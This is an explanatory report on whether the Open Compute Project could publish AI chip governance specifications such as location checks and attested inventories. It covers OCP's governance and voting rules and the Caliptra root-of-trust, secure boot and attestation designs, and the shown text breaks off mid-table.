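# The Open Compute Project as a venue for AI chip governance requirements

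## What are the Open Compute Project and AI chip governance?

The Open Compute Project (OCP) is a nonprofit consortium that publishes designs for data center hardware, including servers, racks, power supplies, cooling equipment, and network switches. Facebook, now Meta, launched it in 2011, and by early 2025 more than 400 companies had joined, including the largest cloud operators and the chipmakers that supply them. AI chip governance, a newer and less settled subject, covers the rules and technical means that a government or other outside party could use to check or limit where advanced AI chips go and what their owners do with them. OCP has no known project on AI chip governance, and it is an open question whether it could write such means into specifications that much of the industry already builds to.

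Smuggling has made AI chip governance a practical concern. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, yet *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025. That figure rests partly on guesses about undetected trade. Congress may soon respond with the Chip Security Act, which would require exported advanced AI chips to carry or be covered by a mechanism for detecting diversion. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on December 3, 2026, to attach the act to the annual defense bill.

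### What OCP publishes, and why companies share it

OCP began as a way to save money on electricity and buildings. In its launch statement, Facebook (2011) reported that its new data center in Prineville, Oregon, used 38 percent less energy than its older sites for the same work and cost 24 percent less to build out. The site's power usage effectiveness, the ratio of all the energy a data center draws to the energy that reaches its computers, was 1.07, compared with 1.5 at the older sites. This means cooling and power conversion added 7 percent to the computers' energy use, down from 50 percent. Facebook then gave the designs away, including the mechanical drawings of the server racks and battery cabinets.

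OCP's founding partners were Intel, Rackspace, Goldman Sachs and the engineer Andy Bechtolsheim, according to Facebook (2021). Microsoft joined in 2014 and Google in 2016, according to Data Center Knowledge. The trade magazine Mission Critical notes that the foundation that runs OCP is a 501(c)(6) organization. This is the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce, which exist to advance their members' common business interests. The foundation has no public mandate or regulatory powers.

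Companies share hardware designs with competitors, including one that Facebook says cost tens of millions of dollars, mostly because hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest data centers, such as Google, Meta and Microsoft) buy this hardware and do not depend on selling it for their income. If several of them ask for the same rack, more suppliers will make it. The Open Compute Project's *Realizing the Open Data Center Ecosystem Vision* (2025) describes the alternative as separate efforts whose competing requirements slow everyone's construction. For example, Google wrote the specification for a cooling unit named Deschutes, which any supplier may manufacture or improve. Its parts come from several vendors, so a data center owner need not depend on one of them. Members standardize the parts on which they do not want to compete. Meta's *Open Hardware Is the Future of AI Data Center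 Infrastructure* describes the aim as a common standard that encourages "interoperability while still allowing for differentiation".

AI has increased the scale of this work. Nvidia contributed the rack and compute-tray designs for its Vera Rubin generation, for racks drawing up to 250 kilowatts (Mitchell, *Nvidia backs open standards for AI factory builds*, October 2026). OCP's summit that month drew a reported 15,000 people, a record (Martin, *6 Big Intel, AMD And Nvidia AI Data Center Announcements At OCP*, 2026). But the approved contributions listed in *Delivering an Open Data Center Ecosystem for AI* (Open Compute Project, 2026) are about engineering, and none concerns who may use a chip or in which country. They cover direct-current power, energy storage, telemetry, Ethernet links between accelerators, wider racks, cluster layouts and chiplets.

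### How a server starts, and how its owner can trust it

OCP's specifications matter to chip governance because AI chips often travel inside finished servers, and OCP does much of its work at the server level. *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer Servers* (2026), a Department of Justice announcement, describes an indictment involving servers that contain US-made chips.

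One example of an OCP design is Meta's Clemente, a tray about 4.5 centimeters tall that slides into a rack and holds two Nvidia GB300 modules. The tray contains a general-purpose processor (CPU), which runs the operating system and assigns work, and AI accelerators, in this case graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the large amount of arithmetic that AI models need. Such a server normally also has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that stays on when the main machine is off. Operators can use it to restart the server, read its temperatures and install updates remotely. Each of these parts runs firmware, the low-level software that starts before the operating system. An attacker who alters firmware is working at a lower level than every other defense, and wiping the disk will not remove the alteration.

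Suppose a California cloud company installs one such tray in a rented hall in Dublin. When nobody from the company is in the building, a repair contractor bribed by a rival loads altered firmware onto an accelerator so that it leaks customers' data. Four mechanisms help the company detect the change.

The first is the root of trust, the small, protected part of a chip or board on which all its other security checks depend. It typically contains a secret key unique to that device and start-up code that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-center chips.

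Secure boot is a start-up process that runs only firmware signed with an approved key. The manufacturer signs each genuine release, and the root of trust checks the signature before any of the firmware runs. The contractor cannot forge the signature, so the altered firmware never starts. The signature check alone would not stop him if he had stolen a signing key, or if he reinstalled an old, genuinely signed release with a known vulnerability.

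Measured boot deals with that case by keeping a record. Before each piece of firmware runs, the device computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the code changes, and folds it into a running value *m*:

*m*(new) = H( *m*(old) ‖ H(code) )

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Software can add to the record but cannot set it to an arbitrary value, so the final *m* depends on every piece of software that ran and on the order. Measured boot by itself does not block any software from running.

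The company still has to read the record from California and know that the contractor has not faked the reading. Attestation is a device's signed statement of its identity and the firmware it is running, which a remote party can check. The company sends a random number, and the device signs it together with *m*, using a key that traces back to the root of trust. The company checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares *m* with the values for approved firmware. Because the random number is new each time, the contractor cannot reuse an earlier response that passed.

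The company learns from the attestation which chip replied and what firmware it started, but not where the chip is. If the contractor had left the firmware alone and driven the tray to another country, the attestation would look the same.

### What makes a feature a governance feature

A governance feature is a hardware or firmware function that lets someone other than the chip's owner verify or limit where or how the chip is used. The case for putting such functions in hardware is that few companies make chips and that chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical objects that nobody can copy. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule for them can leave the rest of the electronics industry unaffected. Four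 kinds of feature matter most for OCP, and the Dublin tray can illustrate all of them if we suppose that the US Commerce Department is now the one asking the questions.

Location verification means checking that a chip is where its owner says it is, through signed signals, inspection or other means. For example, the US Commerce Department may want evidence that a tray of chips it approved for export to Dublin is still there.

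An attested inventory is a list of the chips an owner holds in which a fresh signature from the chip itself backs each entry. A dummy box can carry the right label, but it has no device key and could not produce the signature. The inventory could therefore help inspectors detect the kind of deception alleged in a case that US prosecutors brought in March 2026 against three employees of the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the group helped send at least $2.5 billion worth of servers to China and used fake equipment to fool an American inspector, according to *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026). The list also needs a location check or a visit, because a genuine chip in Shenzhen could still produce a signature over a network link. Jacob Feldgoise, co-author of a study of tracking methods at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think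 tank, told Tavenner that inventory tools currently fall short on security.

Compute metering counts the operations that chips perform. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and O'Gara and colleagues cite it as an example of a rule that hardware could help verify. An Nvidia H100 accelerator might sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 100,000 of them would pass that threshold in roughly 29 days, but each chip's meter would read only 10²¹. Detecting the training run therefore requires adding up the readings and knowing which chips worked together, so O'Gara and colleagues treat verifying how a cluster is wired as a separate mechanism.

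Licensing is the most restrictive mechanism because it can stop a chip from working. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid license, which could be a signed message allowing a set number of hours or operations. When that allowance runs out, the owner needs a new license. O'Gara and colleagues reserve this for futures in which the risks warrant it, or for dealings with less trusted actors.

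All four draw on mechanisms from the previous section. A license check verifies a signature, much as secure boot does, and an attested inventory repeats attestation across a fleet. But a governance feature makes the owner answerable to someone else, whereas a security feature protects the owner from an attacker. In the Dublin example, the circuits could be identical in both cases, with differences only in who holds the approved keys, who receives the signed report, and what happens when the report is bad.

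That change has technical consequences. A cloud company worried about a dishonest contractor will help protect the check by locking the data hall and monitoring its cameras. But an owner who has resold the tray to a prohibited buyer wants the check to fail, and either of them can tamper with the chip for as long as necessary. A root of trust that is secure enough for the cloud company may therefore be too weak for Commerce. O'Gara and colleagues call for tamper resistance against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. They also warn that careless designs could expand government surveillance or expose trade secrets. These risks are small when the reports go only to the owner.

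The distinction between a security feature and a governance mechanism can be unclear. An honest exporter may want a cheap way to prove that its chips have not been diverted. The outside party also need not be a government. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip designers might use such mechanisms to enforce their own terms of service, for instance against customers who wire gaming GPUs together for AI training. A fair test is whether the owner can turn the function off without penalty. If so, it is a security feature or a convenience, but if the owner would forfeit a license, a supply contract or legal standing, it is a governance mechanism.

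### A specification, a purchase condition and a law

Open Compute Project (OCP) specifications are voluntary, and the only consequence of ignoring one is that a company can't use the associated product label. OCP's site describes two labels. "OCP Accepted" is for products that comply with an approved specification and whose makers have contributed the design files, and "OCP Inspired" is for compliant products whose makers have not contributed the files.

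The same document gains force when a large buyer puts it in a purchase contract. The supplier can still refuse, but it would lose the order, and a hyperscaler's order can be very large. Sellers can impose conditions too. According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026, that foreign "neocloud" customers (newer companies that rent out AI computing) would have to run Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia program that can keep track of chips so that the US government can audit them. The software is a governance feature by the definition above, and Nvidia made it a condition of sale before Congress had passed the Chip Security Act.

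A law binds buyers and sellers, with penalties for violations, but it may contain little engineering detail. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the House committee text of the Act, which counts periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism" alongside hardware, firmware and software mechanisms. Under that wording, the Commerce Department could accept audits without anyone redesigning a chip. If it wanted a technical method instead, someone would have to specify the message formats, keys and tests, and an OCP specification is one place where engineers could do that.

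## Who decides what OCP publishes?

A document becomes an OCP specification when the Steering Committee votes to approve it. In September 2025 that committee had 14 members, and Google, Meta and Microsoft employed seven of them. OCP Foundation staff and volunteer leaders jointly decide which working groups may form, and a board of directors approves new areas of work. No government had a seat on the board or the committee in late 2025. An official who wanted a location-verification clause in an OCP specification would have to persuade companies to propose it and vote for it.

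### Members, fees and votes

OCP had more than 500 corporate members by October 2025, according to Converge Digest's *OCP Adds AMD, ARM, NVIDIA to Board*. Each joins at one of four regular tiers or at a separate tier for startups, and higher tiers carry more votes. The figures below come from OCP's *Tiered Membership Requirements and Benefits Policy* (2024) and *Membership Levels & Overview*.

| Tier | Annual fee | Votes in Steering Committee elections | Volunteer leadership posts allowed |
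|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | On request | 0 | One |
| Community | $5,000 | 0 | One |
| Silver | $25,000 | 1 | Up to 15 percent |
| Gold | $40,000 | 2 | Up to 20 percent |
| Platinum | $50,000 | 3 | Up to 25 percent |

A large company can easily afford even the Platinum fee, so money alone probably does not determine who has influence. Drafting a specification also takes months of engineers' time, which a hyperscaler can spare more easily than a small supplier can. A small firm that sells location-verification software could still join at the bottom tier for $5,000 a year, submit its own specification and vote for project leads, but it could not vote for the committee that would judge its draft. The tier rules do not distinguish by country, so a Chinese member has the same votes as an American member paying the same fee.

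### The board and the staff

Until October 2025, OCP's board consisted of representatives from Google, Intel, Meta and Microsoft, OCP's chief executive, and Andy Bechtolsheim, who sits as an individual. AMD, Arm and Nvidia then joined after two years on an advisory board. Converge Digest reports that OCP planned to fill their advisory seats through an open call to its members. David Ramku of Meta has chaired the board since early 2025, when he took over from a Microsoft executive.

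In *Beyond the rack*, Huang and Hsiao link the expansion to the growth of AI data centers and to Intel's shrinking share of server processors. They suggest that Amazon's cloud business, Broadcom or OpenAI could be next. The expansion matters for chip governance because Nvidia and AMD, which sell the kind of accelerators that US export rules restrict, now help run the organization that would have to host the work.

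Under the Open Compute Project's *Operating Structure and Policy* (version 3.1.0, effective March 19, 2024), the board's main power over technical work is to approve or refuse new top-level projects. These are the broad groups in which members work, such as Server, Storage and Security. The board does not vote on individual specifications.

The staff have considerable day-to-day control. No smaller group can form inside a project without their agreement. They can replace a volunteer leader who stops participating, appoint someone to a committee seat when no qualified candidate comes forward, and end a project. Only they can amend the operating policy, and the chief executive has the final say on its text. The bylaws override the policy where the two conflict.

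### The Steering Committee

The operating policy gives the committee one representative for each top-level project, plus three co-chairs. Each project's participants elect their representative for a two-year term from candidates whose employers are Silver, Gold or Platinum members. The Foundation picks the co-chairs, who also serve two years and also vote on specifications. (The policy's glossary assigns that choice to the board, so it is unclear whether the staff or the directors make it.)

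The Open Compute Project's *Steering Committee Agenda & Notes* (2025) for September 4 of that year lists two co-chairs and 12 project representatives. Their employers were:

| Employer | Members | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 3 | Co-chair, Networking, Cooling Environments |
| Google | 2 | Data Center Facility, Security |
| Intel | 2 | Co-chair, Hardware Management |
| Microsoft | 2 | Rack & Power, Sustainability |
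| AMD | 1 | Server |
| Arm | 1 | Open System Firmware |
| Nokia | 1 | Telco |
| Nvidia | 1 | Time Appliances |
| Samsung | 1 | Storage |

Twelve of the 14 therefore worked for companies that had a board seat or would get one the following month. The individuals are mostly engineers, and under the policy they are supposed to represent their projects, but their employers pay them. OCP's code of conduct, which is part of the policy, bars all participants from using OCP "as a platform for personal or commercial interests", and a representative who violates it can lose the seat.

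On a second, undated Open Compute Project (OCP) roster, a Microsoft employee holds the Security seat, Google takes over Rack & Power, and a seat for Ampere Computing replaces Nokia's Telco seat. This is probably the later roster, because Ampere's seat represents AI Computing Continuum, a project that OCP still described in April 2026 as recently launched. Google, Meta and Microsoft each have the same number of seats on both rosters.

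The rosters appear to conflict with one of OCP's limits on concentration. Under the membership policy, an organization may hold only one seat on each governing body, and OCP counts every Steering Committee seat except those of the chair and vice chair as a leadership position. Yet Meta, Google and Microsoft each had two project representatives on the committee in September 2025. Either OCP does not treat the committee as a governing body under this rule, or it does not enforce the rule strictly. The rosters are more consistent with the percentage caps, since two of 12 representatives is about 17 percent and a Platinum member may hold 25 percent.

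### From a workstream to a signed license

Work on a specification usually starts in a workstream, a small group with one goal and often only one document to write. The parent project's leaders and the Foundation's staff must approve the workstream. Under the operating policy, its leads should preferably come from at least two member companies, and colleagues from the same company can't share the leadership. An older set of OCP slides describes the lead's job as holding regular calls, keeping minutes, tracking what each company contributes and sorting out the legal terms with OCP.

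A specification is of little use if a company that helped write it can later demand royalties from everyone who builds to it, so OCP prefers that all participants sign a contributor agreement before they start drafting. The agreement, adapted from one by the Open Web Foundation, sets common terms for the rights they will grant when the document is finished.

The group then chooses how much detail to specify. In the policy's housing analogy, a base specification might require a dwelling of a certain size with a door, a design specification makes it a house or a block of apartments, and a product specification adds the plumbing and wiring. For location checks, a base specification might define the message that an accelerator must answer, while a design specification would identify which component on the board holds the signing key. A single document can contain all three levels.

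The project leads review a finished draft and, if they approve it, pass it to the Steering Committee, which reviews it, gives feedback and votes. If the vote succeeds, the contributors sign a final agreement that names the specification and its version number, and the grant of rights takes effect. OCP never owns the intellectual property. Its licenses let anyone use and modify the contributed material without a fee, so a manufacturer could copy a server specification, delete a location clause and build the rest.

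New versions and smaller revisions go back to the committee. The project leads and the project's representative can approve errata without the committee, but errata may correct only what is already in the document, so nobody could use one to add a location check to a server specification that the committee had already approved.

### L.O.C.K. as an example

L.O.C.K., a specification for managing the keys that encrypt data on storage drives, shows how a security proposal reaches the committee. Version 1.0 had a 15-minute slot on the September 2025 agenda, which had four other items, including Meta's Clemente tray. Google and Microsoft, which buy drives in very large numbers, sponsored it along with the drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm.

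That was almost certainly too short for a technical review, and the meeting does not seem to be meant for one. According to the agenda, members are supposed to read the documents and the presentation in an online system when they receive a notification. This suggests that sponsors explain a proposal at the meeting and that the detailed reading, and perhaps the vote, happens elsewhere. The agenda records no votes, so it does not show whether the committee approved L.O.C.K.

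The sponsors had a strong position before the meeting. Five of the 14 committee members worked for them, two each at Google and Microsoft and one at Samsung. L.O.C.K. also came through the Storage project, whose representative worked for Samsung. The operating policy does not require members to abstain on their own employer's proposals, though the bylaws might.

A group of buyers and suppliers agreed on a problem, wrote a document together and brought it to a committee on which several of them sat. OCP exists for this sort of cooperation. L.O.C.K. protects the data of whoever owns the drive, so both the buyers and the sellers had a commercial reason to want it. But a location check would mainly serve a third party, so its sponsors would need another reason to spend their engineers' time on it.

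### What "consensus" means

Under OCP's operating policy, each project community chooses its leads and its committee representative "by consensus", a term the policy does not define. But the membership rules give a Platinum member three votes in Steering Committee elections and a Community member none, which implies a weighted ballot. Perhaps communities vote only when more than one candidate stands.

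The policy refers to voting on specifications but does not mention consensus. It sets no threshold or quorum for these votes and gives a company that loses no way to appeal. The only threshold it gives the committee is a majority vote to extend a new project that has missed its 12-month deadline. The omissions may be deliberate, since the policy describes itself as "not a process document", and the bylaws may supply the missing rules.

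Who holds power depends heavily on the approval threshold. If a simple majority of all 14 members were enough, the seven from Google, Meta and Microsoft would need one more vote to approve a specification over everyone else's objections. If approval had to be unanimous, Nokia's single representative could block one. The lack of a written approval standard could also matter outside OCP, because the US government has its own test for what counts as a consensus body.

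### Requirements documents, new projects and the five tenets

OCP also publishes "requirements documents", which the operating policy describes as best practices, recommended guidelines or templates. These need approval from the project leads, the project's committee representative and the Foundation, but not from the full committee. (The glossary lists "the Steering Committee" where the main text lists its representative.) Such titles are common. The contributions OCP announced in April 2026 included one on requirements for energy storage systems and another on what network operators require from Ethernet links between accelerators.

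A requirements document is the easier route for a proposal with narrow support. A handful of people could approve one that sets out what a location check should be able to do, without asking the other 13 members of the committee. But a product earns an OCP label by complying with a specification, which a requirements document is not. A hyperscaler could still cite the document in a purchase contract, and an agency could use it instead of writing its own engineering description.

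Creating a new top-level project for chip governance would be much harder. The sponsors would need a formal recommendation to the staff, volunteer leads from member companies, a support plan reviewed by the Steering Committee and Foundation, and the board's approval. The project would then have 12 months to establish itself, including by securing contributions from at least two corporate members. If it failed to do so, it would face termination unless the committee granted an extension.

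It would also have to satisfy at least four of OCP's five tenets, which are efficiency, impact, openness, scale and sustainability. Security, public policy and legal compliance are not among them, although OCP has a Security project anyway. Sustainability must be one of the four, which is awkward for chip governance. Supporters might argue that a reliable record of where an accelerator has been makes it easier to resell instead of scrapping it, but that seems a weak basis for a whole project.

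A workstream inside an existing project avoids both the board and this test. Ideas that are not ready have two other routes. The Future Technologies Initiative hosts open discussion of technology that is years from the market, but it has no licensing arrangements, so its groups must move into an ordinary project before OCP can publish a specification. A "strategic initiative" is for work that could take about 18 months and does not yet have widespread support. Anyone may suggest one, and the Foundation makes the final selection with the committee's co-chairs. A strategic initiative would be a natural way for the Foundation's leadership to test members' interest in location verification.

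### What the labels demand

To earn either of OCP's product labels, a product must comply "100%" with a specification and meet at least four of the five tenets. For OCP Inspired, compliance with a base specification is enough. OCP Accepted requires compliance at the design or product level, and design files detailed enough for "a person of ordinary skill to manufacture or modify" the product. Under the operating policy, a contributor who submits such a package must also include the source code, which covers firmware.

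A server maker can meet the stricter standard because much of its product is sheet metal, circuit boards and open firmware. A company that sells AI accelerators is unlikely to publish its chip designs. If a location check depended on circuits inside the accelerator, OCP Inspired would be the realistic label for the accelerator.

The rule on full compliance makes a specification's wording important. If the specification states that an accelerator "must" answer location challenges, one that cannot answer them doesn't qualify for either label. If the word is "may", an accelerator can comply fully without the feature.

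### A location specification on the same path

Suppose a cloud company and a chipmaker, both Platinum members, want to export accelerators with less paperwork. They propose a specification that requires each accelerator's root of trust to sign replies to location challenges from an outside party. They plan to write it in a workstream and take it to a full vote, so that products can carry a label. OCP has no such proposal, but its rules show where this one could fail.

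| Stage | Who could stop it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the workstream | Project leads or Foundation staff | Decide that the topic is outside the project's charter |
| Signing the contributor agreement | Any company whose patents the design needs | Refuse the terms and leave the group |
| Project review | Project leads | Withhold approval or keep asking for changes |
| Committee vote | Steering Committee members, in a number the policy does not state | Vote against it |
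| Final agreement | Any contributor | Decline to sign for the finished version |
| Use in products | Any manufacturer | Leave the feature out and give up the label |

The sponsors' first real decision would be which project to take their proposal to. Security is the obvious choice, but a security proposal can go to whichever project covers its hardware, as L.O.C.K. did when it went through Storage. A location check could plausibly go to Server, Hardware Management or, if it relied on precise timing, the Time Appliances Project. In September 2025, the representatives of those three projects worked for AMD, Intel and Nvidia respectively, and Security's worked for Google. The choice of project determines which leads review a draft specification. It matters even more for a requirements document, because the project's representative could block it alone.

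Opponents could most easily object on the basis of the charter, by arguing that a group of hardware engineers is the wrong place to settle who may use a chip. They would not need to argue that location checks are bad policy. The staff might welcome this argument, since they need to keep more than 500 members, some of whom would see the proposal as export enforcement. The sponsors could respond by describing the feature as an inventory tool for owners and not mentioning governments. That version would be more likely to be accepted, but it would leave open who receives the reports and what happens after a failed check.

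The vote favors whatever the hyperscalers agree on. A proposal would have half of the committee behind it if Google, Meta and Microsoft all supported it, and could not win even a simple majority if all three opposed it. If they split, the result would be harder to predict and the chip companies would have more influence. Those companies held five seats in September 2025, counting Intel's co-chair and excluding Samsung.

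The proposal may be more likely to be weakened than rejected. Members who dislike it but want to avoid a public quarrel with a large customer could ask the sponsors to make the location check optional. The committee could then approve the specification, every contributor could sign, and a manufacturer could earn the OCP Inspired label for an accelerator without a location check.

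## What do OCP's root-of-trust specifications already provide?

A specification for location checks could build on work OCP has already published. A chip that follows OCP's root-of-trust documents can prove which individual chip it is and what firmware it started, and a new owner can take control of it from the previous one. None of the documents covers where the chip is or gives a government any role in checking it. OCP publishes the major versions of the specification for Caliptra, the most important piece, but four companies control the code through a separate organization.

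### How Caliptra derives its keys

Caliptra is a block of circuitry, with its own small processor and firmware, that a designer copies into a larger chip such as a CPU, GPU or storage controller. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification (revision 2.1) calls the scope "deliberately minimalistic", on the grounds that companies can agree on and adopt a narrow design faster. Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, counts 1.64 million logic gates in the full version, which is very small compared with an AI accelerator's tens of billions of transistors. About 62 percent of those gates are for cryptography.

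The keys all derive from a device secret, a random value unique to each chip. The factory burns a scrambled seed for this secret into fuses, which can be set only once, and only Caliptra's hardware can unscramble the seed. At each cold start, the hardware recovers the secret, derives the chip's first key pair from it, and erases it without ever exposing it to software. During production, the manufacturer signs a certificate for the public half of that key pair, with an expiry date at the end of the year 9999.

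Caliptra then derives a further key for each stage of start-up. It uses a method called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) from the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry standards body. Each stage computes a secret *s* for the next one:

*s*(next) = HMAC( *s*(current), measurement )

HMAC is a hash function that takes a secret key as well as a message, and the measurement includes a hash of the code that is about to run. (TCG left the exact contents open, as Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE* notes, so each design has to settle them.) The current stage also derives a key pair from the new secret and signs a certificate for it that lists the measurement. In Caliptra the result is a chain of five kinds of key:

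| Key | What it adds to the chain | Who signs its certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | The device secret | The manufacturer |
| Local identity | Random bits that the owner may burn into the chip | The device identity key |
| First-stage key | Hash of the first firmware stage, debug settings, the owner's firmware-signing key | The local identity key |
| Runtime key | Hash of Caliptra's main firmware | The first-stage key |
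| Keys for other parts of the chip | Measurements of the chip's other firmware | The runtime key |

The running value *m* in measured boot only records what ran. DICE also gives altered firmware a different secret, so it cannot sign with the genuine firmware's key. If the contractor in Dublin had stolen the signing keys and loaded his own version of Caliptra's firmware, his version would start, but its certificate would list a hash that didn't match the genuine firmware's.

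Most of an accelerator's firmware runs outside Caliptra. In the simpler "passive" mode, the accelerator's own start-up code hashes each piece of firmware and stores the hash in Caliptra before running that firmware. Caliptra can hold eight of these hashes before its main firmware loads, and a chip that exceeds the limit must disable attestation until the next cold start. Malicious firmware could record false hashes for whatever runs after it, but it can't falsify its own hash because an earlier stage has already recorded it. Version 2 added a "subsystem" mode in which Caliptra itself checks and authorizes the rest of the firmware.

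The owner's random bits protect against someone in the supply chain copying the device secret and later impersonating the chip. A buyer can burn in new random bits on arrival, which changes every key below the device identity in a way the thief cannot reproduce. The chip has only two slots for these bits, so a second-hand buyer may find both already used.

The device identity stays the same through every resale, which would help anyone trying to trace diverted chips. That could change. CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists a Microsoft talk at OCP's October 2026 summit on letting a chip regenerate its certificate chain, with each refresh producing a cryptographically separate identity. Tracking would then depend heavily on whether the manufacturer could still link the new identity to the old one.

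Caliptra's threat model includes attackers with physical access to the chip. It covers those who disturb the chip's voltage or infer secrets from its power use, but excludes anyone who removes the lid of the chip's package.

### How a remote company checks the chip

The company in California would normally reach an accelerator through the tray's baseboard management controller. The controller and the accelerator exchange messages in SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard from DMTF, an industry body that writes protocols for managing computers. Palmer (2023), in *Attestation of System Components v1.1*, sets out the steps for OCP:

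1. The controller asks for the accelerator's certificates and checks each signature, up to the manufacturer's root certificate.
2. It sends a challenge, and the accelerator signs the response. A counterfeit that had copied a genuine chip's certificates would fail here, because it would not have the private key.
3. It collects the signed measurements and checks that signature too.
4. It can compare the measurements with a list of approved values.
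5. If a check fails, it may repair, isolate or disable the accelerator, or admit it anyway.

The company can't rely on the controller's verdict if the contractor has tampered with the controller as well. *Platform Security Overview* (Andersen and Edery, 2021), an unfinished OCP draft, describes an alternative in which the controller only passes messages along. A computer outside the server issues the challenge, and the controller returns the accelerator's signed answer unchanged. A compromised controller could drop the messages but could not forge a reply.

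An export authority would need something like this second design because it would have no reason to trust a server controlled by a suspected smuggler. The authority would also need a network connection to the chip and an up-to-date list of approved firmware. The draft doesn't specify where trustworthy lists would come from, and contains only a note reminding its editors to work this out.

### Versions and adoption

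AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra at OCP's summit in October 2022, with version 0.5 of the specification. The specification went to OCP, while work on the circuit design and firmware would take place at the CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project for open-source chip designs. Russinovich described this split in Microsoft's launch post, as did AMD's technology chief in OCP's announcement.

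Version 1.0, which covered identity, measurement and attestation, followed in 2024. *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon* (Shah, 2024) reported in April that companies were already integrating it into chips. Version 2.0, which Microsoft dates to April 2025, added post-quantum signatures, which a future quantum computer should not be able to forge. Each of the chip's certificates now carries one conventional and one post-quantum signature, so a verifier that checks both is safe unless an attacker can break both. Version 2.1, which CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced in October 2025, included the L.O.C.K. system for storage keys. Version 2.2, on the program for the October 2026 summit, lets a chip receive its start-up firmware over USB.

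It is much harder to find out which chips contain Caliptra. As of late 2026, no maker of AI accelerators appears to have said publicly that a product on sale includes it. There seems to be no confirmation for Microsoft's Maia 200, AMD's MI400 series, or Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin generations. A Microsoft post, *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), refers to "broad adoption" but names no chips. Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in a named product, but that product is a control chip for servers, not an AI accelerator. A line in Kelly's slides about deployment in all new Azure servers in 2025 refers to a separate Microsoft chip that stores cryptographic keys, not to Caliptra.

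The lack of announcements is weak evidence that the chips lack Caliptra. Chipmakers do not always advertise their security blocks, and designing a chip takes years, so a block finished in 2024 might only now be reaching products. After the 2022 summit, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted that Microsoft and Google would require it from their suppliers, which would give chipmakers a strong reason to include it.

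However, an accelerator can attest without Caliptra. NVIDIA documentation describes a public service that supplies the company's own certificates for checking its devices. A rule requiring signed attestation over SPDM could therefore apply to more chips than one requiring Caliptra, at least until chipmakers disclose which of their chips use it.

### Who controls Caliptra

The four founding companies make up Caliptra's technical committee. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* slides, the committee decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote and also controls the project's governance and trademark. If each company has one vote, three must agree, so it takes two companies to block a change.

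Outsiders still have considerable freedom. Anyone can attend the meetings, contribute code after signing a free agreement, or build the design into a chip under its open-source license. A chipmaker could add a location function to its own copy without asking permission. But under the specification, companies are meant to use the code unmodified, and the committee decides who may use the Caliptra name. Version 2 includes a second small processor for firmware specific to each chip, where chipmakers could put extra functions without changing the shared core.

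OCP's Steering Committee cannot change Caliptra by itself. If it approved a specification requiring accelerators to answer location challenges, Caliptra's code would stay the same until three of the founders agreed to change it. Meta had the most Steering Committee seats in September 2025 but has none on Caliptra's committee. AMD and Nvidia had only one Steering Committee seat each, but they hold two of the four seats on Caliptra's committee, so together they could block a change that Google and Microsoft both wanted.

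### OCP's rules for secure boot

OCP's own documents apply more widely than Caliptra because they set requirements for any server component with firmware. Kelly's *Hardware Secure Boot* describes how a component should start. The first code to run sits in read-only memory, and fuses hold a hash of the firmware signer's public key. The start-up code copies the public key and the firmware into internal memory so nobody can swap them after the check. It then hashes the key and, if the result matches the hash in the fuses, uses the key to verify the firmware's signature.

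Components must also refuse outdated firmware, even if it has a valid signature. This would stop the contractor in Dublin from reinstalling an old release with a known flaw. A component that fails a check must not become permanently unusable. It should instead enter a recovery process, and the recovery firmware also needs a valid signature.

The rules on keys strongly favor the owner. A customer must be able to take complete control of a device, either by replacing the manufacturer's keys or, on devices that require two signatures, by adding its own keys. Neither signature may then override the other. Kelly also forbids manufacturers to keep "master unlock keys", backdoor keys or recovery keys. An attacker who exploits a firmware flaw should not be able to install a new key and revoke the owner's, which would amount to stealing the device.

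Caliptra uses the two-signature approach, in which both the manufacturer and the owner sign the firmware. If the chip's fuses contain a hash of the owner's key, Caliptra rejects any firmware without that owner's signature. Otherwise, it takes the owner's key from the firmware image and includes it in the attestation, so a verifier can see whose key controls the chip. If a buyer in another country replaced the Dublin company's key with its own, the next attestation would reveal the change, but a buyer who left the old firmware in place would go unnoticed.

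These rules would make some governance features difficult. A license the owner could not remove would need a key outside the owner's control, and the rules are meant to eliminate most such keys. The manufacturer's signature is an exception. A manufacturer that must sign every release can refuse to sign one that omits a location check, but the owner can refuse to install one that includes it.

### Attestation and who holds the keys

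*Attestation of System Components* requires each device to have a hardware root of trust, a unique identity and secure boot. A device must also answer challenges, which is optional in SPDM. Its measurements must cover everything that affects its security, including any debug mode that would let someone read its memory. The specification dates from November 2020. Version 1.1, from June 2023, added OCP's rules for using SPDM, and the Security project has since moved the text to GitHub. An IBM engineer edited the specification, with contributors from Broadcom, Google, Intel, Meta and Microsoft, among others.

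Palmer lists the keys involved and who controls them. The "provisioner" is the organization that gives the device its identity, usually the manufacturer.

| Key | Who holds it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Provisioner's certificate key | Provisioner | Certifies the device's identity |
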